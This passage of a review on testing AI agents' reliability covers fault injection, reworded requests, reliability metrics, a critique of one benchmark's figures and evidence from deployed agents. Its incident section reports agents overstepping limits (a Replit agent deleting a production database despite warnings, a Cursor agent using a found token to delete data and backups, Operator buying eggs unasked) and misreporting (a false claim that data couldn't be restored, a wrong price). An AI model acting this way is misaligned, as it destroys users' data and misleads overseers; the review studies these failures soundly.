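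The main study, with 1,944 planned runs, compared advice on recovery with a neutral reminder to continue. It used other faults, and these are the full successes with the neutral reminder:

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 36 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 17 of 32 |
| One-second rate limit | 35 of 36 | 25 of 34 | 17 of 34 |
| Five-second rate limit | 35 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 16 of 34 |
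| Forged verification | 36 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 17 of 33 |
| First three writes rejected | 0 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 34 |
| Permission withdrawn after a write | 0 of 36 | 0 of 34 | 0 of 33 |

GPT-4.1 did about as badly without faults as with the milder ones. The records were correct in all 32 of its fault-free runs, but it skipped required steps in 15 of them, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it recovers. In the last row, the agent can't finish, and the best it can do is report honestly that the work is half done, which is still scored as a failure.

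Advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 65.7% to 57.4% and made no clear difference for the other two models. In all 20 cases where the agent succeeded only with the neutral reminder, the fault was a rate limit, and the advised agent stopped without calling another tool. The advice included the line "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have encouraged the agent to stop early.

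A later version of the advice did better. On new variants of the tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with a neutral reminder. On familiar tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without advice. But the harness had received the "lost" replies before hiding them, so its advice could include the new issue's number, which it would not have if the reply were really lost. Removing the numbers hardly changed the results, though the advice still contained other information about what had happened.

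Strong models also failed a harder test, in which the report had to cite the new issue's number and the first three writes were rejected. The original retry limit blocked the direct solution. After Sachin Gupta raised the limit, a scripted agent succeeded, but the GPT and Claude models failed all 24 runs with the rejected writes. They gave up after two or three rejections without changing anything.

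The stated limits are that all the tasks are small and closely related, that the injected faults don't reflect how often real ones occur, and that no person checked the automatic grading of what agents wrote.

### Failures without an error

Tasks can also go wrong when every tool call succeeds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings go through, but the total is over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid €900 for an abandoned trip.

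Trofimov and Novikov list eight such anomalies. Three begin with an unknown outcome: a duplicated change, a missing change, and a compensating action for something that may never have happened. The other five can occur without an error. The last column of the table is an assessment of whether a state check would detect each anomaly.

| Anomaly | Example | Visible in the end state? |
|---|---|---|
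| Residue | the flight survives the cancelled trip | yes |
| Premature change | a company sends a job offer before approving it | only if the test stores messages |
| Contaminated change | invitations name a room that the agent later released | only if the test stores messages |
| Conflicting changes | two agents publish incompatible edits to one file | sometimes, depending on which came last |
| Phantom consequence | a supplier acts on an offer that the company then withdraws | no, it is outside the records |

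The list comes from reasoning about possible sequences of events, so it doesn't show how common each anomaly is. Preventing these anomalies usually requires a feature in the tool, such as a price quote before purchase or a hold that expires.

Few tools have standard labels for such features. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's standard labels can show that a tool call is safe to repeat, but not that the tool accepts a key, offers a status check or can undo its work. A tool may still have these features and have them described elsewhere.

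### From one application to another

The studies agree that a stable key prevents duplicates if the service honours it, and that an agent also needs some way to learn what happened. They agree less about how much the model matters. Jiapeng Li attributes 53% of the explained variation in duplicates to the model when reading back can show whether the action took effect, but only 8% when it can't. The GitLab results are consistent with the 53% figure, since GPT-4o mini failed some of the recoverable cases that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed.

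These general findings should also hold for an airline or a bank, because they follow from how requests and replies travel, but the percentages won't. A GitLab user can close a duplicate issue in seconds, while a second plane ticket may be non-refundable and a second email can't be unsent. The rates also depend on how many of a company's tools accept keys, how quickly changes become visible, and how long a delayed request can still take effect. A company could find out the first two from its own tools, but Li notes that few services publish the third.

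## Experiments that apply all the stresses together

A customer may phrase a request oddly while the booking system is slow. Most of the experiments described so far apply one stress at a time, so they can't show whether an agent that handles rewording and faults separately can also handle them together. To find out, testers vary the wording and the faults in one experiment and repeat each combination.

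### The reliability surface

Gupta expresses an agent's success as a function of all three conditions, called the reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average pass^k over all tasks, with requests reworded at level ε and tools failing at level λ

Suppose R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.84. If a tester picks a task at random, rewords it at level 0.2, switches on the faults for level 0.2 and runs it twice, there is an 84% chance that both runs succeed.

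Gupta derives three measures from the surface. The volume adds up R over every condition:

V = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∫₁^K R(k, ε, λ) dk dε dλ

Here K is the largest number of runs considered. The volume summarizes an agent's overall reliability in a single number, which makes it easy to rank agents. A perfect agent scores K − 1, so volumes from studies with different values of K aren't comparable until each is divided by its maximum. The volume also gives every condition equal weight, although a company may see light rewording every day and heavy faults once a year.

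The gradient is the slope of the surface in each direction:

∇R = (∂R/∂k, ∂R/∂ε, ∂R/∂λ)

The slope of the success rate with respect to each stress shows which extra stress would do the most damage from a given starting point. If success falls from 90% to 85% as λ rises from 0 to 0.1, the slope is −0.5 per unit of λ. Comparing this slope with the one for ε is risky, because ε and λ are labels for test setups and a step of 0.1 means something different on each scale.

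The threshold is where R drops below a level θ that the company considers acceptable, such as 90%. It shows how much stress the agent can tolerate. Many combinations of stress usually reach the same level, such as heavy rewording with no faults or light rewording with a few faults, so the threshold is a boundary rather than the single point (k*, ε*, λ*) that Gupta describes. A tester has to decide which parts of that boundary matter.

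Eight runs of each task under one combination of ε and λ are enough to estimate pass^k for every k from 1 to 8, so different values of k don't need separate experiments.

### How two stresses can interact

The table gives invented success rates for two agents.

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 95% |
| Reworded requests | 85% | 85% |
| Tool faults | 85% | 85% |
| Reworded requests and tool faults | 75% | 55% |

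A tester who stopped after the third row would rate the agents as equal. For Agent A, the two losses of 10 points add up to 20. Agent B loses 40 points, twice as much as the separate tests suggest. The difference is called an interaction, and a tester can calculate it from the four success rates:

I = R(both) − R(reworded) − R(faults) + R(normal)

This gives 0 for Agent A and −20 points for Agent B.

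Agent B might behave this way because unfamiliar wording makes it search more before it books, and every extra call can go wrong. In the earlier example, an agent that recovers from 80% of faults succeeded on 82% of travel tasks, which averaged 5.4 calls. Its success rate would drop to 75% if rewording raised the average to 8 calls.

Stresses can also overlap. If the same difficult tasks fail under rewording and under faults, combining the two might leave success at 85%.

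Another sensible way to predict the combined result is to assume that the stresses act independently. Each stress then leaves the agent with a fixed share of its success, and the prediction is 95% × (85/95)², or 76%. Adding the losses gives a similar prediction of 75%, but the two methods differ widely when the losses are large.

### The ReliabilityBench experiment

Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long superseded. Each ran 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with three rewording levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two fault levels (0 and 0.2).

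Each of the two models ran in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning in writing and calling a tool. Reflexion does the same but also critiques its failures in writing and tries to improve on them. Every combination ran twice, which makes 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared fault types, bringing the total to 1,280.

The table shows the main results. The first six rows are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the counts follow from the experiment's design.

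| Result | Reported rate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, both designs | 96.88% | 155 of 160 runs |
| Rewording at 0.2, both designs | 88.12% | 141 of 160 runs |
| ReAct, original wording | 97.5% | 78 of 80 runs |
| ReAct, rewording at 0.2 | 90.0% | 72 of 80 runs |
| Reflexion, original wording | 96.3% | 77 of 80 runs |
| Reflexion, rewording at 0.2 | 86.3% | 69 of 80 runs |
| Faults from which ReAct recovered | 80.9% | 38 of 47 faults |
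| Faults from which Reflexion recovered | 67.3% | 35 of 52 faults |
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 79 of 80 runs |
| Partial replies only | 97.5% | 78 of 80 runs |
| Mixed faults | 96.25% | 77 of 80 runs |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 75 of 80 runs |

Gupta reports that success fell to 84.0% when rewording and faults were applied together. GPT-4o scored 95.0% with the original wording and 88.75% with rewording at 0.2, a drop of 6.25 points, compared with 8.75 for Gemini.

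Gupta concludes from these results that rewording exposes real weaknesses, that faults do more damage than rewording, that the simpler ReAct design holds up better under stress, and that rate limits are the most harmful fault. Gupta also concludes that pass@1 overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%.

### Checking the claims against the counts

The rewording result is the strongest. Gemini failed 5 runs with the original wording and 19 with the reworded requests. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would be about 3 to 14 points. But each of the 20 tasks was run eight times at each level, so two badly affected tasks could account for all 14 extra failures. Both models and both designs did worse on reworded requests, which supports the result, although all were tested on the same tasks.

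The 84.0% is harder to interpret. Gupta presents it as the pass^2 value for a point on the surface, next to 96.88% for the point with no stress. Each point has 20 tasks and two designs, or 40 pairs of runs, so pass^2 can move only in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and neither figure is a possible value. The 96.88% is the share of single runs that succeeded with the original wording, and half of those runs had faults switched on. With 80 single runs, the nearest possible value to 84.0% is 67 successes, or 83.75%.

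A similar mistake seems to affect the comparison of models. Gupta reports a difference of 0.62 points between their overall pass^2 scores. That difference equals 3 of 480 single runs, but pass^2 is scored on pairs, and 0.62 points would be 1.5 of 240 pairs, which is impossible because the number of pairs must be whole.

The claim that faults do more damage than rewording doesn't match the published losses. ReAct lost 7.5 points from each, and Reflexion lost 10.0 from each. The exact match for both designs could be a coincidence, or Gupta may have reported the same figures twice by mistake. The slopes given for faults are also ten times too large. A loss of 10 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 is 0.05 for each 0.1 increase in λ, not 0.50.

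*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that noise from tools did more damage than noise from users, the opposite of what Rabanser and colleagues found. Such rankings depend on how much of each stress the tester applies, and the agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study encountered very few faults.

If Gupta's fault figures are right, they are some evidence that faults and rewording interact, though Gupta doesn't make this argument. With the original wording, ReAct failed only 2 of 80 runs. Even if both failures were among the 40 runs with faults, faults lowered its success rate by at most 5 points. The reported average loss of 7.5 points is then possible only if faults did more harm to reworded requests. By the same reasoning, Reflexion lost at most 7.5 points with the original wording, against a reported average of 10.0.

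The evidence for ReAct over Reflexion is weak. On reworded requests, ReAct succeeded in three more runs out of 80. Its higher recovery rate could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +31 points. Reflexion showed no benefit, though, and it made 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct.

Gupta reports surface volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion, but these look like plain averages over the six measured points. They can't be volumes as defined, because the definition covers every ε and λ from 0 to 1, and the experiment went up to only 0.2 on each scale, or 4% of that area. If the figures are averages of pass^2, they correspond to 108 and 105 of 120 pairs of runs, a difference of three pairs.

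The evidence for ranking the faults is weaker still. Rate limits, the worst type, caused only two more failures in 80 runs than mixed faults did. Even the gap between rate limits and timeouts, the mildest type, would arise by chance about one time in five. A mixture of faults should score close to the average of its parts, and it did, with a success rate of 96.25% against an average of 96.67% for the three separate types. This gives little support to Gupta's suggestion that a mixture may help agents adapt, which is based on mixed faults doing less harm than rate limits alone.

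None of the published figures supports an overestimate of 20% to 40%. The widest gap between pass@1 and pass^2 is on travel and shopping tasks, where ReAct's pass@1 of 87.5% is 17% higher than its pass^2 of 75.0%. The fall from 96.88% to 84.0% under combined stress amounts to an overestimate of 15%. Larger values of k would widen the gap, but Gupta ran each combination only twice. The travel and shopping figures are consistent with four tasks in each area, not the five that the paper describes.

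Gupta's cost comparison also has a problem. The 480 runs cost $0.12 with Gemini and $9.77 with GPT-4o, about 82 times as much. But both models processed about 1.19 million tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for), and GPT-4o's listed prices were only 33 times Gemini's for both input and output. The reported costs would require output to make up about three-quarters of GPT-4o's tokens but only a ninth of Gemini's.

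Rewording lowered success on this small set of tasks, and agents that passed nearly everything under normal conditions did noticeably worse under combined stress. The experiment doesn't establish which agent design or which fault is worse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) adds that the benchmark covers only two models and short tasks (about 2,500 tokens per run).

### Later experiments with combined stress

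*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) is the largest later test of combined stresses. It tested seven models on single tool calls, with stresses that affected the tool's description, the user's request, the returned data or how the tool ran. A run succeeded if the agent chose the right tool, supplied the right details and gave the right final result.

They then tested five pairs of stresses, such as a self-contradictory request combined with returned data that contained competing answers. Each model attempted each pair 16 times at medium severity and 16 times at heavy severity, for a total of 560 runs per level across all models.

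Zheng and colleagues compared the success rate under combined stresses with the rate under the more damaging stress alone, and concluded that combinations often do more harm than separate tests suggest. But two stresses that act independently will also do more harm together than either does alone, so the table compares the combined results with two fairer predictions, calculated from the published averages and a success rate of 97.9% without stress.

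| Average success rate | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| More damaging stress alone | 62.1% | 29.2% |
| Less damaging stress alone | 88.7% | 72.2% |
| Both, predicted by adding the losses | 52.9% | 3.5% |
| Both, predicted if the stresses act independently | 56.3% | 21.5% |
| Both, as measured | 44.8% | 20.0% |

At medium severity, the combination was 8 to 11 points worse than predicted for independent stresses, which suggests that the stresses interact. At heavy severity, the result almost exactly matched the prediction. These predictions are approximate because they use averages over all the models and pairs.

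The two most harmful pairs of stresses both included competing answers in the returned data. In two cases, models scored higher under the pair than under the more damaging stress alone, by 11.4 and 7.7 points. Zheng and colleagues don't read this as improved robustness, since an obvious error message can make a confusing situation easier to judge. They left out combinations on which nearly every model failed, so the averages may understate the harm.

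Measuring how an early fault affects later steps requires tasks with more than one tool call. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) varied the length and difficulty of tasks while rejecting 0%, 10% or 30% of tool calls. Performance fell most on tasks with more missing items to fill in and more misleading options, which is consistent with the idea that longer tasks give faults more chances to do harm.

*DuMateBench* (2026) combines missing information, unstable conditions and cluttered workspaces in the same tasks. One experiment increased the clutter by adding old versions, duplicates and corrupted content to the files. Five agents using the same model, Opus 4.8, lost between 1.67 and 20.08 points. DuMate, the agent that shares the benchmark's name, lost the least. A surface measured with one agent design may therefore not apply to another.

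*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models but alters only one part of the agent's input at a time. Each change removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. All ten models did worse, losing an average of 21.8% of their normal score on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

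Xu and colleagues ran 300 altered tasks per model on each benchmark but had only 25 normal tasks for comparison. For a model that succeeds on 32% of normal tasks, 25 runs give a standard error of about 9 points. The small normal sample makes every estimated loss uncertain, however many altered runs there are.

### A surface or an overall score

Rabanser and colleagues summarise reliability as an average:

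overall score = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency and robustness are each the average of three scores, so the scores for getting the same outcome every time and for tolerating faults each make up only a ninth of the overall score. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result.

Safety has its own score, 1 minus the share of runs that break a rule multiplied by the average severity of those violations.

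Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores for 15 agents. Four of them show what the average can hide.

| Accuracy | Overall score | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

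The agents with 46.7% and 27.6% accuracy have the same overall score. The weaker one is less predictable but more consistent and robust, partly because failing steadily raises its scores on those two measures. The agent in the last row fails five tasks in six and still scores 0.69. The overall score deliberately leaves out ability, so a company that looked only at it could choose badly.

The average also can't show how the stresses interact. Rabanser and colleagues tested faults, environment changes and rewording separately, so Agents A and B from the invented example would get identical robustness scores.

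*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same framework to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Agents' accuracy on this benchmark is now too high to tell them apart. The most accurate agent also gave the most consistent results, but no agent's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance. The separate scores are worth reading because a single average would have obscured this difference.

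The surface has different limitations. Its values depend partly on ability, so a low value may mean that the tasks are hard rather than that the agent is fragile. An agent that passes the same half of its tasks under every condition has a flat surface at 0.5. The surface also counts all failures equally, whether the agent politely declined or refunded the wrong customer. If a tester reduces the surface to a volume, an agent that handles faults badly can get the same score as one that handles rewording badly, as with the overall score.

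### How many runs a good test needs

Interactions are expensive to measure because the calculation combines four success rates, each with its own error. For n independent runs at each of the four points and a success rate near p, the smallest interaction that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(4p(1 − p) / n)

At a 90% success rate with Gupta's 80 runs per point, this comes to 19 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an interaction nearly as large as Agent B's.

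The table compares four designs for testing one agent. The costs are based on the average cost per run in the ThinkingBox tests, about 9 cents for GPT-5.4 and 32 cents for Claude Opus 5.

| Design | Runs | Smallest interaction it would usually detect | Cost with GPT-5.4 | Cost with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta's grid: 6 points, 20 tasks, 2 runs each | 240 | 27 points | $22 | $77 |
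| Full grid: 4 levels of each stress, 100 tasks, 8 runs each | 12,800 | 6 points | $1,152 | $4,096 |
| Four corners: each stress on or off, 200 tasks, 4 runs each | 3,200 | 6 points | $288 | $1,024 |
| Five stresses: half of all combinations, 100 tasks, 2 runs each | 3,200 | 6 points per pair | $288 | $1,024 |

These figures are rough. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces a test's precision, but using the same tasks under every condition increases it. Time can be a bigger constraint than money. Iannillo and colleagues needed about 58 hours for 1,350 runs on consumer computers, and at that rate the full grid would take more than three weeks.

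For most companies, the four corners of the grid are the best place to start. They cover the normal condition, each stress alone and both together, the minimum needed to measure an interaction. The full grid takes four times as many runs and detects the same interaction no better. Its extra points help a tester find where success begins to fall, and a few of them can be added later around that threshold.

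The company can usually drop points where an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, because they reveal little about differences. If it needs pass^8, it can run every task eight times in the normal and combined conditions and fewer times in the others.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that starting from normal conditions and switching on one stress at a time reveals nothing about two factors that matter only in combination. The study ran eight of the 16 combinations of four factors, chosen so that interactions between pairs didn't distort the estimates for single factors. However, this design can't always separate one pair's interaction from another's.

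With five factors, half of the 32 combinations are enough to separate the effects of every pair. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this method to study how five design choices affect small language models, running the 16 combinations with an odd number of choices switched on. For testing agents under five stresses, such as typos, irrelevant facts, renamed tools, timeouts and outdated data, the combinations with zero, two or four stresses are a better choice because they include the normal condition. Either half mixes each pair's effect with the joint effect of the other three factors, so the method works only if such three-way effects are small.

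### Paired faults and fewer tasks

Testers can compare agents more precisely by exposing them all to the same faults, as Suresh Babu and Agrawal did with their shared fault schedule. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) replays the same random seeds under each condition. It also injects faults into the underlying network, below the interfaces it compares, so that no interface gets an easier version of the fault.

A shared seed alone doesn't guarantee the same faults when agents make different calls. A tester can fix this by computing each fault from the seed, the tool's name and the number of times the agent has already called that tool. The second attempt to confirm a booking then gets the same fault no matter how many searches the agent ran before it.

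Some runs will still receive no faults by chance. Of the 450 runs in which Iannillo and colleagues switched faults on, 55 received none, and excluding them raises the average loss from 60% to 67%. The main comparison should keep such runs, because an agent may avoid faults by making fewer calls, which is an advantage. Reporting the number of faults per run alongside the score lets readers see how much of the difference in scores it explains.

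Repeated runs matter even when no stress is applied. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on those tasks takes about nine full runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

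Detecting a difference on a single task takes more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting one model upgrade required about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart required 39 to 113 runs.

A company that only wants to choose between two agents may not need to run every task. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to find what share of the tasks would have been enough to pick the same winner. Partial runs were allowed to pick the wrong winner in at most 5% of cases and to reach no decision in at most 25%. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks and τ-bench 25%, but the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. These figures apply to unstressed scores and to the agents already on those leaderboards. For a combined-stress test, a pilot of a few dozen tasks at the four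 corners would show how much the results vary and therefore how many tasks the full test needs.

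## Evidence from agents in use

Nearly all of these experiments ran in simulated systems or on isolated copies of real ones. To test whether their scores carry over to real use, researchers could measure pass^k for several agents and count how often the same agents fail in a company's live system. None of the production studies discussed here does this, and there may be no published study that does. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from surveys, usage data and incident reports.

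### How teams keep agents in check

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. The paper concludes that reliability is the top development challenge. In the survey, 38% ranked "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance includes robustness and scalability as well as reliability, so the share who would have ranked reliability alone first is unknown.

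Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark, so few could have reported a pass^k score. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used fixed rules.

Teams also limit what agents can do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Most of the interviewed teams laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and some gave the agent read-only access. The survey probably over-represents people in the researchers' professional networks, and the agents used models from 2025.

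Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found similar caution in a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement appeared less common on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%). A language model made these classifications, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

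A benchmark usually tests the agent without this human help. If an agent gets 10% of bookings wrong and a reviewer catches four-fifths of the errors, only 2% of bookings reach customers with errors. The live service then looks much more reliable than the benchmark score suggests, but the company is paying for the reviewer.

### What incident collections can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports, including 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. Someone was harmed in 87 of those 92. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 695 incidents from two older databases to classify how interactions between people and agents go wrong.

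Neither collection gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend that registries also publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls. Without such figures, a rise in reports could result from worse agents, more agents or greater press interest.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline. Each rebuild contained the hazard identified in the report, such as a test program connected to a live database, and nearly all had a matched control without the hazard. A program checked the end state for harm. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

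### Three incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community, after receiving empty results from it. The agent did this despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. SaaStr lost 1,206 executive records and a similar number of company profiles. The agent then wrongly told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he later restored it.

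The empty results make this partly a failure of fault tolerance, although the agent's explanation that it "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause. The end state contained a large collateral change. Comparing the whole database would have caught it, but only if the test included the production records. A check after Lemkin recovered the data would have found nothing wrong.

Wang and colleagues' rebuild also suggests that agents behave inconsistently. They wiped the production records in about half of the sessions, so a single test run would have missed the danger about half the time, while five runs would have exposed it about 97% of the time. The records survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. This supports Replit's remedy of separating the databases, under which agent sessions now connect to the development database.

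In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes a smaller mistake by OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him and reported the price as $19.68.

The correct end state was an unchanged list of orders, so checking against a golden state or change list would have caught the purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation, which points to inconsistency, but rare lapses are hard to find by repetition. If an agent skips the confirmation once in 50 runs, 20 test runs have only a 33% chance of showing it. Rewording the request might also have helped, by showing whether "find" and "have delivered" together led the agent to treat a question as an order.

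The third case began with a tool error on 24 April 2026, while a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent's credentials didn't match, so it searched unrelated files, found a powerful access token and deleted the production database. The backups were stored with the live data, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the hosting company's system deleted both without asking for confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

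This was a failure of fault tolerance because the agent should have stopped and reported the mismatch. The table gives a judgment of which tests would have caught each incident.

| Incident | Would probably catch it | Would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | repeated runs, comparing all records including production | a check of the requested software change alone |
| Operator | a check that forbids any new order | injected timeouts, or a check that the agent found eggs |
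| PocketOS | a lasting credential fault, with the token within reach | brief timeouts, or a check of the test environment alone |

A sandbox test can expose a failure only if someone has put the hazard into the sandbox, so a benchmark with no production database can't show that an agent would delete one.

### Checking records in a live system

A real airline has no golden state for tonight's requests, because nobody has worked out the right bookings in advance. Other customers book seats while the agent works, so comparing the database before and after includes their changes. The airline also can't undo Bob's booking and let the agent try nineteen more times, so it can't measure pass^20 on live requests.

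Some results also take months to appear. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe insurance agents whose mistakes become visible only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

The airline can deal with the second problem by labelling every change with the run that made it. It can make up for the missing golden state by using invariants, which are rules that every correct state must satisfy. For example, confirmed reservations must never exceed the number of seats. It can also use reconciliation, which compares two separately kept records, such as reservations and card payments.

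Invariants and reconciliation can both miss Bob's duplicate booking. If the plane has spare seats and he paid twice, the seat rule holds and every payment matches a reservation. To find the error, someone has to compare the records with what Bob requested. Fowler made this kind of comparison informally when his credit card app alerted him to the eggs. Little published evidence exists on how many agent errors either check catches.

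Two of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had a language model score its confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. The random sample is important because such judges often accept false claims of success. If auditors check n randomly chosen runs and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so they need about 300 clean runs to support a claim of 99% reliability and 3,000 for 99.9%.

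A company can also run an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them, as three of the interviewed teams did, or replay a failure afterwards. Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 sessions and had the same model choose again five times. They classified 14 of the sessions as rare slips, so most of the mistakes recurred often enough for an engineer to test a fix. Failures described in public reports are harder to replay because the reports often leave out the conversation that led to the mistake.

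Automatic monitors may need retuning when an agent's underlying model changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor tuned on one model did little better than chance on another, with an AUROC of 0.527, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After retuning on the new model, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

### How realistic the faults and rewordings are

Many fault-injection tests make between 5% and 30% of tool calls fail. There is little public data on how often tools fail for agents in live use. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, but it counts failed calls to the language model, not to tools. The table compares its figures with error rates from tests. The last column assumes errors are independent.

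| Source | What it counts | Error rate per call | Chance of an error in ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, February 2026 | model calls in live systems | 5% | 40% |
| Datadog, March 2026 | model calls in live systems | 2% | 18% |
| *EmailBench* (2026) | tool calls in email tasks | 0.3% to 3.2% | 3% to 28% |
| ThinkingBox | tool calls in business tasks | 16% to 25% | 83% to 94% |
| Gupta's medium profile | injected faults | 17.5% | 85% |

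If live tools fail about as often as live models, Gupta's rate is too high for an ordinary day. It may be realistic for an outage, because real errors cluster. Rate limits accounted for 60% of the errors in Datadog's data in February and almost a third in March. Rate-limit errors therefore fell from about 3% of calls to less than 0.7%, and a single value of λ can't represent both months.

ThinkingBox's error rate is high partly because agents requested actions its tools didn't support. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), the share of runs with at least one failed action ranged from 1.2% to 46.7% across five models in the same environment, so error rates depend partly on the agent. Runs with errors succeeded 19 to 42 percentage points less often, but difficult tasks may have caused both the errors and the failures.

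Testers can use live services instead of inventing faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites MCP-Atlas, a benchmark whose tools run on production servers and return real rate limits and mismatched data formats. Two agents tested at different hours may face different faults, which makes them harder to compare.

There is even less data on how real requests vary. Anthropic studied 500,000 cases where its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped by itself and another 500,000 where users interrupted it. In 13% of the stops, the agent needed to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 5% they changed what they wanted.

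These are shares of stops and interruptions, not of all requests, and programmers may not write like airline customers. Even so, they point to a gap in the rewording tests, which use paraphrases and typos that leave the correct end state unchanged. When a user changes the requirements halfway through a task, the correct end state changes too, and the agent may already have altered some records. An agent could score perfectly on synthetic rewordings and still handle such changes badly.

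### Does unreliability slow the economic effects?

*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on their reliability study, suggests that lagging reliability may help explain why agents' economic effects have been gradual despite rapid gains on benchmarks. A company can tolerate occasional errors when a person reviews an agent's work, but better average accuracy may not make the agent dependable enough to work alone. The essay presents reliability as one of several barriers.

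The survey evidence fits this account, since teams keep people involved and limit the number of steps. But it doesn't show that those limits reduced economic output, or that more reliable agents would have spread faster. Teams could be just as cautious because of security rules, old software or slow-moving organisations.

The main objection is that rising capability will remove most of the gap. The arithmetic supports this at very high accuracy, since an agent that succeeds in 99.9% of runs must have a pass^20 of at least 0.999^20, or 98%, however its failures are spread across tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability might then matter less, but they think unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy and doubt that LLM agents are on track for it. They expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They also note that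 a straight-line projection of their data would reach full reliability in three years, though they don't believe the trend is linear.

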